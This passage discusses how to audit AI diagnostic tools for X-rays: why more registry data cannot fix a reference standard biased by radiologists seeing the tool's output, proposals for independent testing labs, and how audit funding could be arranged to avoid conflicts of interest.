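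More data cannot correct a biased reference standard. If radiologists everywhere had seen the tool's output before reporting, a registry with thousands of cases would still produce the inflated 89% from the earlier example, only with a narrower confidence interval. To correct the bias, the registry would need some hospitals to read a sample of X-rays without the tool, and those hospitals would have to be paid for the work. The registry would also lack the raw scores unless manufacturers agreed to supply them, and it has no authority to make anyone repair a device.

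The Health Innovation Network, which helps the NHS adopt new technology, has called for national platforms that test algorithms independently, with benchmark datasets. Chow and colleagues note that in the United States, the Coalition for Health AI has proposed a network of assurance laboratories. Such testing would help a hospital choose between products and could catch a faulty new release before it reached anyone. But a benchmark, like a hospital's own archived images, would have missed the fault in the invented example unless someone kept adding recent images from ordinary hospitals.

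Whoever pays for an audit could influence its result. If manufacturers paid a laboratory directly and could choose between several, a strict one would risk losing customers. If hospitals paid, the smallest would stop taking part. Manufacturers could avoid both problems by paying hospitals for each completed audit, with a registry holding the results. At €3,000 a year for each of 50 hospitals, the manufacturer of the invented tool would spend €150,000 a year, or 6% of its income from those hospitals. The payment would have to be the same however many misses the audit found.
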